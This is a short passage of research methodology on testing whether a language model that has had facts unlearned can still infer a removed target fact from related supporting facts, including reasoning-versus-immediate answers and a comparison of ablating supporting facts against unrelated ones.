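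The researchers should ask each question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with room for written reasoning. Models that can't reverse a learned fact, like those Berglund and colleagues studied, may rarely deduce something from several facts without writing out their reasoning, but they might succeed if they write the facts down first. A third test would show the model's answers to questions about the supporting facts to an outsider who doesn't know the targets, and count how many targets the outsider names correctly. Wei and colleagues' judge sees the proposed target in advance, which makes the inference easier.

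For real facts, researchers can't easily produce the second and third models. They could instead remove the supporting facts from some copies of the unlearned model and an equal number of unrelated facts from other copies. If accuracy on the target falls much further in the first group, the model was probably deducing it. If accuracy falls equally in both groups, general damage is the more likely cause.
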